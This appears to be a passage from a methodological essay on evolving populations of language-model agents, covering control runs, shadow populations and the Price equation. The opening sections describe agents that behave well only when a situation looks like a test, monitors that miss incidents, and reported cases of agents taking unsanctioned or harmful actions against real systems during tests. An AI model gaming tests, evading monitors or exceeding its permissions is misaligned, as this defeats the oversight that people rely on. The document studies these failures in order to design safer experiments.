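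Copying rates stayed level at first, as expected, and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and programs had evolved that stopped copying when they received them. These programs appeared not to copy themselves in the test but copied quickly everywhere else.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. This helped, but copying rates still rose. Some programs now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped them up. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and about half of the programs like it would later run faster in the normal environment. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and deleting any running program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

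The same thing could happen in a population of language-model agents. Suppose 80 out of 100 agents stop when told to, 15 never do, and 5 stop only when the situation looks like a test. Screening removes the 15, which lowers the share of disobedient agents from 20% to about 6%, but the test can no longer detect the 5 that remain. If disobedient agents produce 20% more copies per generation than obedient ones, they will make up about 28% of the population after ten generations, even though every agent still passes the test.

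This supports Müller and colleagues' point that a breeder who sees only outward behaviour may miss a rare failure. Boudry and Friederich's dog breeders had the advantage of seeing how their dogs behaved all day. How quickly agents would start to behave differently under test is unknown. In Avida the difference had to evolve through random changes to code, whereas language models already respond to signs that a situation is artificial. When Anthropic rebuilt one of its incidents as a simulation, two newer Claude models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated.

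Training raises a similar problem, because a monitor that reduced the reward whenever it caught something would reinforce whatever it missed. Anthropic's monitor for its hacking tests blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic modified the version it uses in training so that it would not give the model an incentive to evade it.

An experimenter can avoid much of the problem by testing agents without letting the results affect which ones survive. One way is to test exact copies in a separate environment and delete them afterwards. If the results are alarming, the safe response is to stop the whole run instead of removing the agents that failed and continuing with the rest. This approach is expensive and means tolerating some unwanted behaviour, which is acceptable only if the agents are well contained. Starting again and publishing only the runs that passed would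 reintroduce selection, among runs instead of agents.

### Safety against realism

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) chose realistic test conditions in July. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to find out what they can do. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to AISI's technical paper, as quoted by Simon Willison (2026), the attempts failed and the institute knows of no real-world harm.

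The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. Clearer instructions might have prevented some of the actions, but they would not make an open network suitable for agents that multiply and change. In a selection experiment, an agent that got help from outside could leave more copies, and those copies would inherit whatever had led it to get that help.

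Closed environments are safer but provide less evidence about deployment. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30% figure to the real world because the newer models correctly said, before acting, that the environment was simulated, and a model might be more careful if the consequences seemed real. However, Mythos 5 called its surroundings a simulation when they were real, so such a statement alone doesn't show how a model would behave outside a simulation.

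Agents can also look more dangerous in a laboratory than in deployment. In a test that OpenAI built after the attack, agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its consumer product. An experiment without these may find that selection favours behaviour that ordinary customers would rarely see.

Small models are cheap to run, can run offline and are less able to break containment. Toy worlds like Tierra are safer still. But in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, populations built on different models changed in different ways, so a result from a small model may not hold for a large one. The programs in toy worlds also lack the behaviors that language models learn from human text, and those behaviors may be the source of most of the variation that selection acts on.

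Many questions don't need a dangerous setting, though. To test whether a cost rule removes the confirmation step, the travel company needs its usual model, prompts, rewriting method and Friday rule, but the customers and payments can be fake. The experimenter can start with a small model and simple tasks, then change one feature at a time, continuing only if containment held at the previous stage. Changing one feature at a time also shows which change altered the result.

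The tasks should be harmless, and it must be possible to complete them honestly. In OpenAI's hacking test, the 198 of 898 tasks (22%) that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If an agent in a selection experiment must succeed to survive and has no honest way to do so, the only survivors will be lucky or dishonest, and the experimenter will have accidentally selected for cheating.

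### Stopping rules

OpenAI could have stopped the hacking test well before the breach of Hugging Face. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected unusual activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board during the test. They advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The activity continued until it took down the shared service on 4 July, and the breach began a week later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or did not act on.

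It is easy to see in hindsight that the test should have stopped. At the time, the staff had to weigh an odd but apparently limited event against the cost of interrupting the work. An experimenter who writes the rules beforehand doesn't have to make that judgment under pressure. For a population of twenty booking agents, they might look like this, with thresholds chosen only as examples:

| Event | Response |
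|---|---|
| An agent reaches or tries to reach anything outside its environment | Freeze all runs |
| A computer is running an agent that the copying program did not make | Freeze all runs |
| A message or file passes between two runs | Stop both and exclude them from comparisons that need independent runs |
| Records are missing or altered | Stop the run until someone finds the cause |
| More than 5 of the 20 agents ignore a stop instruction in two consecutive checks | End the run and report the result |
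| The run reaches 50 generations, 14 days or $2,000 | End the run |

Freezing a population means cutting off its computing power from outside, which works whether or not the agents cooperate and preserves the files for an investigation. Rana and Singh call for shutdown tests that developers specify in advance. An experimenter should test the freeze on a spare population before the first real run.

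The rules also need to cover cases where no one is sure whether an alert is real. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, and it is working on a system that stops a test automatically when no one responds. Stopping by default is sensible because people can dismiss warnings too readily. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes rejected correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

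Rules that depend on detection are of little use if no one notices the event. AISI spotted unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and then ended its tests. By contrast, US Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter that Anthropic's earliest known incident, from April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic has since found one from January that it had missed for about seven months. One of its newer monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. This is the best argument for the last row of the table, since a run that ends on a fixed date unless someone renews it will stop even if every monitor fails.

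Stopping a run early affects the results as well as the risk. Suppose the experimenter ends every run in which more than five agents ignore a stop instruction, then averages only the runs that reach generation 50. That average will overstate the agents' obedience because it excludes the least obedient runs. The plan should therefore specify how to count stopped runs, for example by reporting how many runs crossed the threshold and in which generation.

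## Control runs that remove selection

Selection, rewriting and chance can each produce a steady trend in a population, so a trend alone is not evidence of selection. Experimenters separate these causes with control runs, which differ in what they keep and what they remove.

### A trend that did not need selection

An early experiment with cellular automata shows how far a population can move without selection. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, that update together by a fixed rule. In the version Norman Packard studied, a cell's next value depends on its own value and those of three neighbours on each side. Seven cells can form 128 patterns, so a rule is a list of 128 outputs. Christopher Langton had proposed that a rule's typical behaviour depends on λ, the share of 1s in this list. He expected rules capable of complex computation to lie near critical values of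 λ, where behaviour changes from orderly to chaotic. Packard put those values at roughly 0.25 and 0.80.

Packard then used an evolutionary algorithm to breed rules that could determine whether a row began with more 1s than 0s. The first rules had values of λ spread evenly between 0 and 1. After 100 generations the values clustered around 0.24 and 0.83, and he concluded that evolution tends to favour rules near the "edge of chaos" when the task is complex.

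Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, ran a similar experiment 30 times with populations of 100 rules. The better-scoring half survived each generation, and mutated combinations of two parents replaced the rest. The rules gathered near λ = 0.5, and none ended up in the critical regions. The researchers then did 30 more runs in which they chose the surviving half at random. By generation 10, most of those rules were also near 0.5.

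This happens because far more rules have a λ near 0.5. About 95% of all possible rules have a λ between 0.41 and 0.59, just as most long series of coin tosses come out close to half heads. If a rule has only 25% 1s, a random change to one output is three times as likely to turn a 0 into a 1 as the reverse. Combining two parents also tends to produce a rule with a λ between theirs. Mitchell and colleagues call the whole effect drift, but most of it is what we have called mutation bias.

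The runs with and without selection looked much alike until about generation 35, although the selected populations reached the middle faster. The selected rules then split into two groups, near 0.43 and 0.57, while the unselected ones stayed in a single group. Because the control populations also moved to the middle, that move can't be credited mainly to selection, and the clearest evidence for selection is the later and much smaller split.

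The control does not explain Packard's result, because the pull towards 0.5 would have moved his rules away from the critical values. Mitchell and colleagues say they don't know why the two experiments gave different results, and suspect that Packard's algorithm had features he did not report.

### Random removal and random parents

A neutral run is a control run without selection. For language-model agents, the experimenter keeps the founders, tasks, population size and rewriting model the same, but randomly chooses which agents leave and which of the remaining agents supply the new prompts. Pilgrim and colleagues did this in their simulated market by replacing two random agents each round.

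A control run has to choose at random both which agents leave and which are copied. If agents leave by lottery but the richest survivors still supply the prompts, selection continues through copying. That half-random version is useful as an extra condition. Comparing it with the full experiment shows whether a trait spread because its carriers lasted longer or because they were copied more often.

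Selection can also remain in a neutral run by accident. If the copying program discards any new agent that crashes on starting and tries again, prompts that cause crashes will become rarer, even though the experimenter has made every planned decision random. Small advantages like this can matter. Mitchell and colleagues worked out what would happen if 51% of their test rows began with a majority of 1s. A rule that turned every cell to 1 would score 51%, and a rule that turned every cell to 0 would score 49%. Nearly all rules in the first generation score about 50%, so that gap would decide which half survived. To avoid this, they used equal numbers of rows with a majority of 1s and rows with a majority of 0s.

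A single neutral run can mislead because its outcome depends on chance. If five of twenty booking agents skip confirmation and every copy is exact, random replacement will eventually lead to either all the agents skipping it or none. The probability that all of them skip it equals the starting share, 25%. An experimenter who does only one neutral run could easily see all twenty skip confirmation and mistake that for the normal effect of copying.

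A neutral run also measures mutation bias only for the prompts it contains. In the cellular automata, a mutated copy of a rule with 25% 1s gained 1.9 extra 1s on average, while a copy of a rule with 50% 1s gained none. Prompts may behave similarly. A rewriting model might lengthen a one-line prompt and shorten a long one, so measuring its effect on the ordinary prompts of a neutral run would reveal little about its effect on the terse prompts of the token market. The experimenter can check by rewriting prompts saved from the selected population, many times each and without selection. *Neutral evolution* (2011), which uses neutral models to study changes in language, similarly recommends measuring the mutation rate independently of the data that the model will test.

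Turnover is harder to match. The experimenter has to choose the number of replacements in a neutral run beforehand, but the number in the real population depends on how its agents fare. In worlds where agents spend resources to reproduce, population size varies too. One solution is to copy both numbers from the real run.

### Shadow populations

*A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) used this method on Echo, a digital world designed by John Holland. Echo's agents fight, trade and mate, and they copy themselves once they have collected enough resources. Each run had a second population, called the neutral shadow. A random member of the shadow reproduced, with the same mutation rate, whenever an agent was born in Echo, and a random member died whenever an agent died in Echo.

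The shadow population keeps the number and timing of births and deaths but removes any link between these events and an agent's genes. Its members have no location and only reproduce and die.

Bedau and his co-authors measured how long each genotype, or set of genes, persisted. Some last a long time by luck, so the researchers looked for the age above which genotypes were more common in Echo than in the shadow. In one setting, that age was about 210,000 time steps. In another, where agents rarely interacted and needed few resources to stay alive, genotypes lasted about as long in the shadow as in Echo. That run had births, deaths and mutations, but its long-lived genotypes were not evidence of adaptation.

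In *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, Standish built a different kind of shadow for Ecolab, which models whole species with equations instead of following individuals. At each step, his program calculates how much every species grows or shrinks, then shuffles these changes among the shadow species. If three species change by +8, −3 and −5, the shadow species change by the same three amounts in a random order. Over a long run, each shadow species does about as well as the average.

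Ecolab studies had counted a new species as successful if it reached 10 individuals, a threshold Standish describes as arbitrary. He compared the real results with the shadow results and found that the threshold should be 50. Between 10 and 50 individuals, the two sets of results were nearly the same, so a species in that range could have got there without any advantage.

Either kind of shadow could work for language-model agents. The individual version takes little compute because its agents don't do any tasks. The experimenter needs only the rewritten prompts, and can test the final ones afterwards to see how they behave. But if agents can edit their own memory or instructions, this version won't include those edits, and the experimenter may mistake changes the agents made themselves for effects of selection.

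To shuffle changes among types, the experimenter must first sort prompts into types, for example by whether they ask for confirmation. In a small population, a type with two agents may then be assigned a change of −5, which is impossible, and any rule for correcting it alters the control. Large changes also tend to happen to common types, so shuffling makes rare types rise and fall more than they normally would. With twenty agents, it is better to draw individual births and deaths at random.

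A shadow can also become a poor match for the real population over time. Bedau and his co-authors note that it often contains more genotypes, because selection isn't removing the badly adapted ones. In *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, Channon reports that his digital world was the first artificial system to pass their test for open-ended evolution. The most serious weakness he then found in the test was how it used the shadow to adjust the results. Restarting the shadow from the real population every few generations limits the mismatch, but each comparison then measures only the change since the last restart.

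Each shadow is also specific to one system, which makes results from different systems hard to compare. *A Generic Neutral Model for Quantitative Comparison of Genotypic Evolutionary Activity* (Rechtsteiner and Bedau, 1999) tests a single neutral model for several systems, with a fixed population size and a fixed number of births per step. The model matched the shadows of two simple digital worlds well. It assumes a fixed number of genes with a fixed number of variants each, which ordinary prose doesn't have.

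### Replaying the births and deaths

In a lockstep run, agents in the control population keep acting. Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns developed this method for Polyworld in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (2011). Polyworld is a simulated world where agents look for food, mate and attack one another. Each agent's genes determine the wiring of the small neural network that controls it.

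The researchers first ran the world normally and recorded the time of every birth and death. They then restarted it from the same initial conditions and blocked all natural births and deaths. The program instead made a child from two random parents at each recorded birth time and removed a random agent at each recorded death time.

The two runs therefore have the same population size at every step. Other features match only on average. Polyworld's genes include the mutation rate, so populations with different genes can mutate at different rates. The agents in the two runs also take different paths and see different things.

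Yaeger and colleagues compared ten pairs of runs, each lasting about 400 generations. They measured the complexity of the agents' neural activity, which is high when parts of a network specialise but still work together. For about the first 4,000 of the 30,000 time steps, complexity rose faster in the populations with selection. It then levelled off in those populations, and by step 7,000 it was higher in the lockstep populations, which evolved without selection. The lockstep populations stayed ahead to the end, averaging about 0.33 compared with 0.275.

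Selection raised complexity at first, when the founders were too incompetent to sustain their numbers, and then held it steady once the agents were good enough. In three of the ten selected populations, complexity jumped a second time late in the run. Complexity rose further in the lockstep populations because random mutation was bringing their genes towards an even mix of 0s and 1s, as it had in the cellular automata. An experimenter who compared only the final populations would therefore wrongly conclude that selection had reduced complexity.

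The statistical test was slightly lenient. Yaeger and colleagues used a threshold of 1.833, which is the 5% level for a one-sided test on ten pairs, but the difference in their experiment went in both directions. This matters little where the gap was wide, but it makes the exact steps at which one group became significantly higher less certain.

A lockstep run can hide indirect effects of selection. Suppose good foragers spread and the population doubles. The crowding may then make every agent more aggressive, as it seemed to in Moroni and colleagues' sugar world. The lockstep population would double on the same schedule and become more aggressive too, so the two runs would show no difference in aggression, even though selection for good foragers had caused the rise in the original run.

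Random removal also changes how long agents live. In the token market, a typical founder started with 1,000 units and lost about 210 a round, so it could not go bankrupt before its fifth round, but a lottery could remove it in the first. To avoid this, the experimenter can choose each agent to remove from those of about the same age as the one that died. Counting the rewrites that led to each final prompt also helps, because two runs with the same number of births can have lineages of different lengths.

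### A lockstep run for twenty agents

Suppose the travel company drops its Friday rule and gives each agent a budget. An agent leaves when its account is empty and pays for a copy when it has saved enough. At the start, five of the twenty agents skip confirmation. As in the earlier example, the rewriting model deletes the confirmation line from one copy in ten and never restores it.

| Week | Deaths | Births | Agents at end of week | Agents that skip, real run | Agents that skip, lockstep average |
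|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 20 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 7 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 17 | 8 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 11 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 20 | 14 | 6.1 |

For the lockstep run, the experimenter restarts the same twenty agents and takes the number of deaths and births each week from the table. In week 2, for example, the program removes six agents at random, picks three parents at random from the remaining fourteen, and has the usual model rewrite the parents' prompts. The last column shows the average result of many such runs.

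The lockstep average rises from 5 to 6.1 only because the rewriting model sometimes deletes the line. Individual lockstep runs have a standard deviation of about 2.6 agents, so the real run's result of 14 is about three standard deviations above the average. Mutation bias and luck are therefore poor explanations for that result.

A neutral run that replaced ten agents every week, as the old Friday rule did, would have averaged 7.8 agents that skip. With 40 rewrites instead of 15, it would have made mutation bias look more important than it was.

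If the real agents can check their balances, some may skip confirmation to save money when they are nearly broke. The lockstep agents should see their balances too, so that this reaction occurs in both runs and isn't mistaken for selection. Some lockstep agents will run out of money without dying, so the experimenter needs a rule for what to show them, such as a balance of zero.

Repeating the lottery a hundred times shows how much of this one record could be due to luck, but not whether a second real population would change in the same way. Finding that out requires more real runs, each with its own lockstep control run, as in Polyworld.

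### Ancestors, descendants and frozen bacteria

Control runs show what would have happened without selection. Experimenters who have stored earlier agents can also compare the evolved population with its ancestors.

The model for this is an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski started in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, all from a single ancestral strain. His laboratory moved a small part of each population to fresh liquid every day and froze a sample every 500 generations. The frozen cells do not grow or evolve, but researchers can revive them years later. A harmless genetic marker gives ancestral and descendant colonies different colours, so researchers can put both kinds of cell in one flask and find out which multiply faster. Lenski's group has also restarted evolution from samples of different ages to see whether a rare trait would appear again.

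Agents are easier to store than bacteria. An experimenter who saves the agents' files throughout the run can later give the founders and the final agents the same new tasks under the same conditions.

Scores from the run itself are less reliable, because the tasks may have changed along with the agents. In the simulated market, all twenty agents in a run answered the same question each round, and the question changed from round to round. Scores could therefore rise between the first and last rounds partly because the final question was easier. Pilgrim and colleagues gave all three conditions the same questions, so their comparisons between conditions in the final round are sound. Testing stored founders and final agents on one new set of questions would make the comparison over time sound too.

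The tasks need to be new because agents can adapt to the old ones. Mitchell and colleagues found this in early tests with a small set of starting rows and a fixed number of steps. Some evolved rules switched the whole row back and forth between all 0s and all 1s and happened to reach the right answer at the final step, but they did very badly on other rows.

An ancestor test shows that inherited behaviour has changed, but not why. Descendants from a neutral run should take the same test. If they have improved just as much, the rewriting alone can explain the improvement.

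### Competition and changes of environment

A higher score on a task doesn't always mean higher fitness. To test fitness, the experimenter can put ten copies of a founder and ten copies of an evolved agent into one population, restore the usual rules for survival and copying, and turn off mutation. If the evolved type takes over in most repeats, it has an advantage in that environment. Unlike a test of single agents, this test can detect advantages that depend on the presence of other agents, such as those of the parasites in Tierra.

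Bedau and his co-authors point out that Echo allows relationships like those in rock, paper, scissors, so an evolved agent may beat its recent ancestors but lose to the founder. Because a single choice of opponent can mislead, the evolved agent should compete against stored agents from several stages. Results may also depend on starting numbers. Repeating the test with two evolved agents and eighteen founders, and then with the numbers reversed, would show whether they do.

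Moving evolved agents into another environment shows whether they have improved in general or adapted to particular conditions. The simulated market's published figures can be used to predict the result of such a swap, because its agents never knew the prices and so could not react to new ones. Both markets paid 100 units per answer, but the accuracy market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, while the token market charged 1 unit per token. The table applies these prices to each population's average accuracy and token use.

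| Population | Gain or loss per round in the accuracy market | Gain or loss per round in the token market |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | −215 | −210 |
| Evolved in the accuracy market | +70 | −343 |
| Evolved in the token market | −350 | −60 |
| Evolved in the neutral run | −65 | −283 |

Agents from each market would do better than the founders in their own market and worse than the founders in the other. A typical agent from either market, starting with 1,000 units, would go bankrupt in its third round after the move. Adaptation to local prices would produce this pattern, but general improvement could not.

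The last row shows why the swap should include agents from the neutral run. These agents would lose much less than the founders in the accuracy market, even though nothing had selected them for accuracy.

Environment swaps can also show how narrow an adaptation is. On rows of 149 cells, the length used in training, the best rules that Mitchell and colleagues evolved classified about 95% of rows correctly, compared with about 98% for a human-designed rule. On rows of 599 and 999 cells, the evolved rules did much worse, while the designed rule did about as well as before. Tests at the original length alone would have made the two seem nearly equal.

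Environment swaps need more care with language-model agents, because these agents can read notes about their surroundings. An agent may fail in the new environment because its notes describe the old one, even if its inherited prompt would work well there. Testing each agent with and without its notes would separate the effect of the notes from the effect of the prompt. Experimenters should also test the founders in the new environment, because it may be harder for all agents.

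### Keeping the model as well as the agents

A saved prompt is only part of an agent. If the company that hosts the model withdraws the model, nobody can run the agent again. Pilgrim and colleagues archived transcripts as well as prompts, so others could still analyse the recorded answers after a withdrawal, but they couldn't ask the agents new questions.

Running the old prompts on a newer model does not solve the problem. Even if founders and descendants both run on the new model, the comparison shows only how that model responds to the two sets of prompts, not what the original population had evolved to do.

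An experimenter who needs comparisons over several years should use a model with downloadable weights and store the weights with the agents, the software and the random seeds. With a hosted model, the experimenter should finish all the ancestor tests, competitions and swaps before the provider withdraws the model. Including the same few unchanged agents in every test session also helps. If their scores change between March and September by more than they usually vary, the service has probably changed, and the March results for one population are not comparable with the September results for another.

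## Measuring the strength of selection

Control runs can show that selection changed a population. To measure how much of the change selection caused, an experimenter needs to know each agent's trait, how many copies the agent left, and how the trait differed in those copies.

### The Price equation

In 1970 the geneticist George Price published an equation that splits the change in an average trait into one part due to selection and another due to copying. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) gives the usual form. Dividing it by mean fitness gives

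Δz̄ = cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is an agent's trait, such as the number of tokens it uses per task, and Δz̄ is the change in the population's average z from one generation to the next. An agent leaves w copies, and w̄ is the average of w.

The first term measures selection. The covariance cov(w, z) is the average of w × z minus the product of their averages. It is negative when agents with a high z tend to leave fewer copies than others.

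The second term measures change during copying. Δz is the average difference between a parent and its copies. The equation multiplies Δz by the number of copies the parent leaves, and E averages this product over all parents.

Suppose four agents use 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens and leave 2, 1, 1 and 0 copies, respectively. The rewriting model makes each copy use 20 tokens more than its parent, and the parents then exit the population.

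| Agent | Tokens (z) | Copies (w) | w × z | w × Δz | Tokens used by copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 | 200 | 40 | 120, 120 |
| B | 200 | 1 | 200 | 20 | 220 |
| C | 300 | 1 | 300 | 20 | 320 |
| D | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Average | 250 | 1 | 175 | 20 | 195 |

The covariance is 175 − 1 × 250 = −75. Mean fitness is 1, so selection lowers the average by 75 tokens and mutation raises it by 20. The average therefore falls by 55, from 250 to 195.

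The weighting by w matters when the rewriting model treats prompts differently. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) explains that a parent that reproduces little contributes little to the second term. Agent D left no copies, so the second term would be the same even if the model would have added 200 tokens to any copy of D. An experimenter who estimated mutation bias by rewriting all four prompts equally often would therefore get the wrong number for this population.

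In the simulated market, most agents survive from one round to the next. The equation still works if the experimenter counts each survivor as one of its own copies, with a Δz of zero unless the agent has changed.

### What the equation leaves open

The Price equation is an accounting identity that holds for any population with known parents and copies, whatever caused some parents to leave more copies than others. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (2023) applies it to cultural change and to learning from rewards as well as to natural selection. Because it is so general, it can't prove that a trait affected survival or copying.

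Fitness is an agent's expected contribution, but the w in the equation is the number of copies it actually left, which includes luck. If the company had distributed the 2, 1, 1 and 0 copies among the four agents by lottery, there would have been twelve equally likely outcomes, one of which gives a covariance of −75. A "selection" effect of −75 would therefore appear about 8% of the time by chance alone. In a real experiment, the experimenter can shuffle the numbers of copies among the agents thousands of times and count how often the covariance is as large as the observed one.

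Luck in measuring the trait causes a different error. Suppose half of each agent's distance from the average came from being given easy or hard tasks that week. Copies don't inherit easy tasks, so they would average 232.5 tokens instead of 195. The first term would still be −75, but the second would be +57.5, even though rewriting added only 20. Testing stored parents and their copies on the same new tasks removes most of this error.

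The second term also combines the effects of everything that makes copies differ from their parents, including mutation bias, agents' edits to their own prompts, and the company's changes to the model. The saved files described earlier can be used to separate these causes.

### How often a useful variant disappears

Drift is so strong in small populations that even a variant with an advantage usually dies out. The chance of this is easy to calculate with the Moran process, a standard model of drift. Each step copies one agent and removes one, so the population stays the same size, and there is no mutation.

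Suppose one agent in a population of twenty carries a new variant. Eventually, every agent will descend from just one of the present twenty. If the variant has no effect, each of the twenty is equally likely to be that ancestor, so the variant has a 1/20, or 5%, chance of taking over.

Suppose each carrier is r times as likely to be copied as each non-carrier, while removal is still random. The number of carriers rises when a carrier is copied and a non-carrier is removed, and falls when the reverse happens. A rise is r times as likely as a fall, regardless of how many carriers there are.

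Let xᵢ be the probability of a takeover starting from i carriers, so that x₀ = 0 and x₂₀ = 1. After the next change there will be either i + 1 or i − 1 carriers, which means that

xᵢ = (r × xᵢ₊₁ + xᵢ₋₁) / (r + 1)

and therefore

xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁) / r

Each additional carrier thus raises the probability by 1/r times as much as the one before. The first carrier raises it from 0 to x₁, and all twenty increases must add up to 1:

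x₁ × (1 + 1/r + 1/r² + … + 1/r¹⁹) = 1

x₁ = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r²⁰)

For a 10% advantage, r is 1.1, and x₁ is 0.0909 / 0.8514, or about 10.7%. When r is 1, the sum in brackets is 20, which gives 5% again. A variant with a 10% advantage is about twice as likely to take over as one with no advantage, but it still disappears in about 89% of runs.

### How many runs it takes

Ten runs would provide little evidence of whether such a variant has an advantage. The chance of at least one takeover would be 40% if the variant had no advantage and 68% if it had the 10% advantage.

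The usual formula for the number of runs needed to distinguish a rate p₁ from a known rate p₀ is

n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With takeover rates of 5% and 10.7%, the result is about 12.1², or roughly 150 runs. In that many runs, a useless variant would take over 7.5 times on average (standard deviation 2.7), and the better one 16 times (standard deviation 3.8). With far fewer runs, the two ranges overlap too much to tell the variants apart reliably.

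This assumes the experimenter knows that the neutral rate is exactly 5%. An experimenter who has to estimate the rate from neutral runs needs about 350 runs of each kind.

Starting with more carriers of the variant greatly reduces the number of runs needed. If ten of the twenty agents carry it at the start, it takes over the population in 50% of runs when it is useless and in 72% when it has a 10% advantage. About 40 runs can tell these apart. Strong selection also takes fewer runs to detect. If a variant starts in one agent and makes its carriers twice as likely as others to be copied, it takes over in about half of runs. Ten runs would then produce three or more takeovers with a probability of about 95%, compared with 1% for a useless variant.

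Takeovers can also be slow. In a Moran process with twenty agents, a neutral variant that takes over needs 380 replacements on average. At two replacements a round, that is 190 rounds, but the simulated market ran for only 25. Random replacement also takes an average of 380 steps to reduce twenty founding lineages to one. Most token-market runs were down to one lineage within about 50 replacements, which suggests that the selective advantage was much larger than 10%. Where selection is weak, comparing how common the variant is after a fixed number of rounds is usually more practical than waiting for a takeover.

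### Why runs count and agents do not

Related agents resemble one another, so a run with twenty agents does not provide twenty independent results. In the earlier lottery with exact copying, where five of twenty agents skip confirmation at the start, all twenty end up skipping it in one run out of four. Treating the final agents as independent, each with a 25% chance of skipping, would put the probability of that outcome at 0.25²⁰, about one in a trillion.

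A formula from survey statistics shows how much information relatives add. If n agents in a run have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent agents. With twenty agents and a correlation of 0.5, the answer is 1.9. Making the population ten times as large would raise it only to 2.0, whereas doing ten runs instead of one would raise it to 19. A larger population does weaken drift, but it can't replace repeated runs.

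Pilgrim and colleagues used one average per run in their significance tests, so their 1,751 agents provided only ten values for each condition. They also used the same ten sets of questions in all three conditions, so later analysts could compare matching runs and remove some of the variation due to question difficulty.

The number of runs limits how small a p-value can be. With three runs in each of two conditions, a two-sided rank-based test cannot give a p-value below 0.1, even if every result in one condition exceeds every result in the other. With four runs in each, the minimum is 0.029.

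Testing more traits requires more runs. Pilgrim and colleagues reported twelve tests and used the Holm-Bonferroni adjustment, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. With five runs per condition, even a perfect separation between two conditions would have given an adjusted p-value of 0.095. They needed at least six runs per condition to get any significant result, so their ten left a modest margin.

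### Traits that change together

In the Price equation, a trait can have a large covariance with fitness merely because it accompanies another trait that affects survival. Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold dealt with this problem in their 1983 paper *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*. Their equation is

Δz̄ = Gβ

For two traits, it expands to

Δz̄₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz̄₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

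Each β is a selection gradient, the change in relative fitness per unit increase in one trait when the other stays the same. G₁₁ and G₂₂ are the heritable variances of the two traits, and G₁₂ is their heritable covariance.

In an example with invented numbers, the first trait is token use and the second is accuracy, in percentage points. The heritable variance is 10,000 for token use and 400 for accuracy, and the covariance is 1,600, which gives a correlation of 0.8. The market charges for tokens, and each additional token lowers relative fitness by 0.002, so β₁ is −0.002. The market does not reward or penalize accuracy, so β₂ is 0.

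Token use then changes by 10,000 × −0.002 = −20 tokens per generation, and accuracy by 1,600 × −0.002 = −3.2 points. Accuracy falls even though no price depends on it.

An experimenter estimates the gradients by fitting relative fitness to both traits at once. This example assumes for simplicity that all the variation is heritable. A fit to accuracy alone would give a slope of −0.008 per point, suggesting that the market selected against correct answers. With token use included, the slope for accuracy would be zero.

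The equation also shows how strongly the market would have to reward accuracy to prevent the decline. In this example, β₂ would have to be 0.008, because the two effects on accuracy would then cancel out (1,600 × −0.002 + 400 × 0.008 = 0). Token use would still fall, but by 7.2 tokens per generation instead of 20.

Such predictions are reliable only for small changes, because the equation assumes that the relation between traits is linear, and often it isn't. In the tests by Lee and colleagues described earlier, a covariance measured among GPT-4o's longer answers would have underestimated the loss of accuracy per token among the shortest answers by a factor of about forty. The experimenter should therefore estimate G again every few generations.

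The equation also leaves out mutation bias, which has to be added separately. If a trait nobody measured affects fitness, its effect will be wrongly attributed to any measured trait that accompanies it. Pilgrim and colleagues chose tokens and accuracy because researchers already knew the two were linked. Other links are harder to anticipate, such as the one they cite between training a model to write insecure code and broad misbehaviour in other settings.

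### Testing a record for drift

The Price equation needs to know who copied whom. Other methods use different records, which may be all that an experimenter has.

| Method | Data needed | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency increment test | Share of agents with one variant | Three time points, or two in each of several repeats |
| Non-neutral evolutionary activity | Share of agents of every type | Two time points |
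| Family-tree test | Each agent's parent and mutations | About 30 separate appearances of a mutation |

The frequency increment test comes from Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin (2013), in *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series*. Under drift alone, a variant is as likely to become more common as less common, so its changes should average zero. Drift also produces larger changes when the variant is near 50% and when more time passes between observations. The test therefore rescales each change:

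Yᵢ = (vᵢ − vᵢ₋₁) / √(2 × vᵢ₋₁ × (1 − vᵢ₋₁) × (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁))

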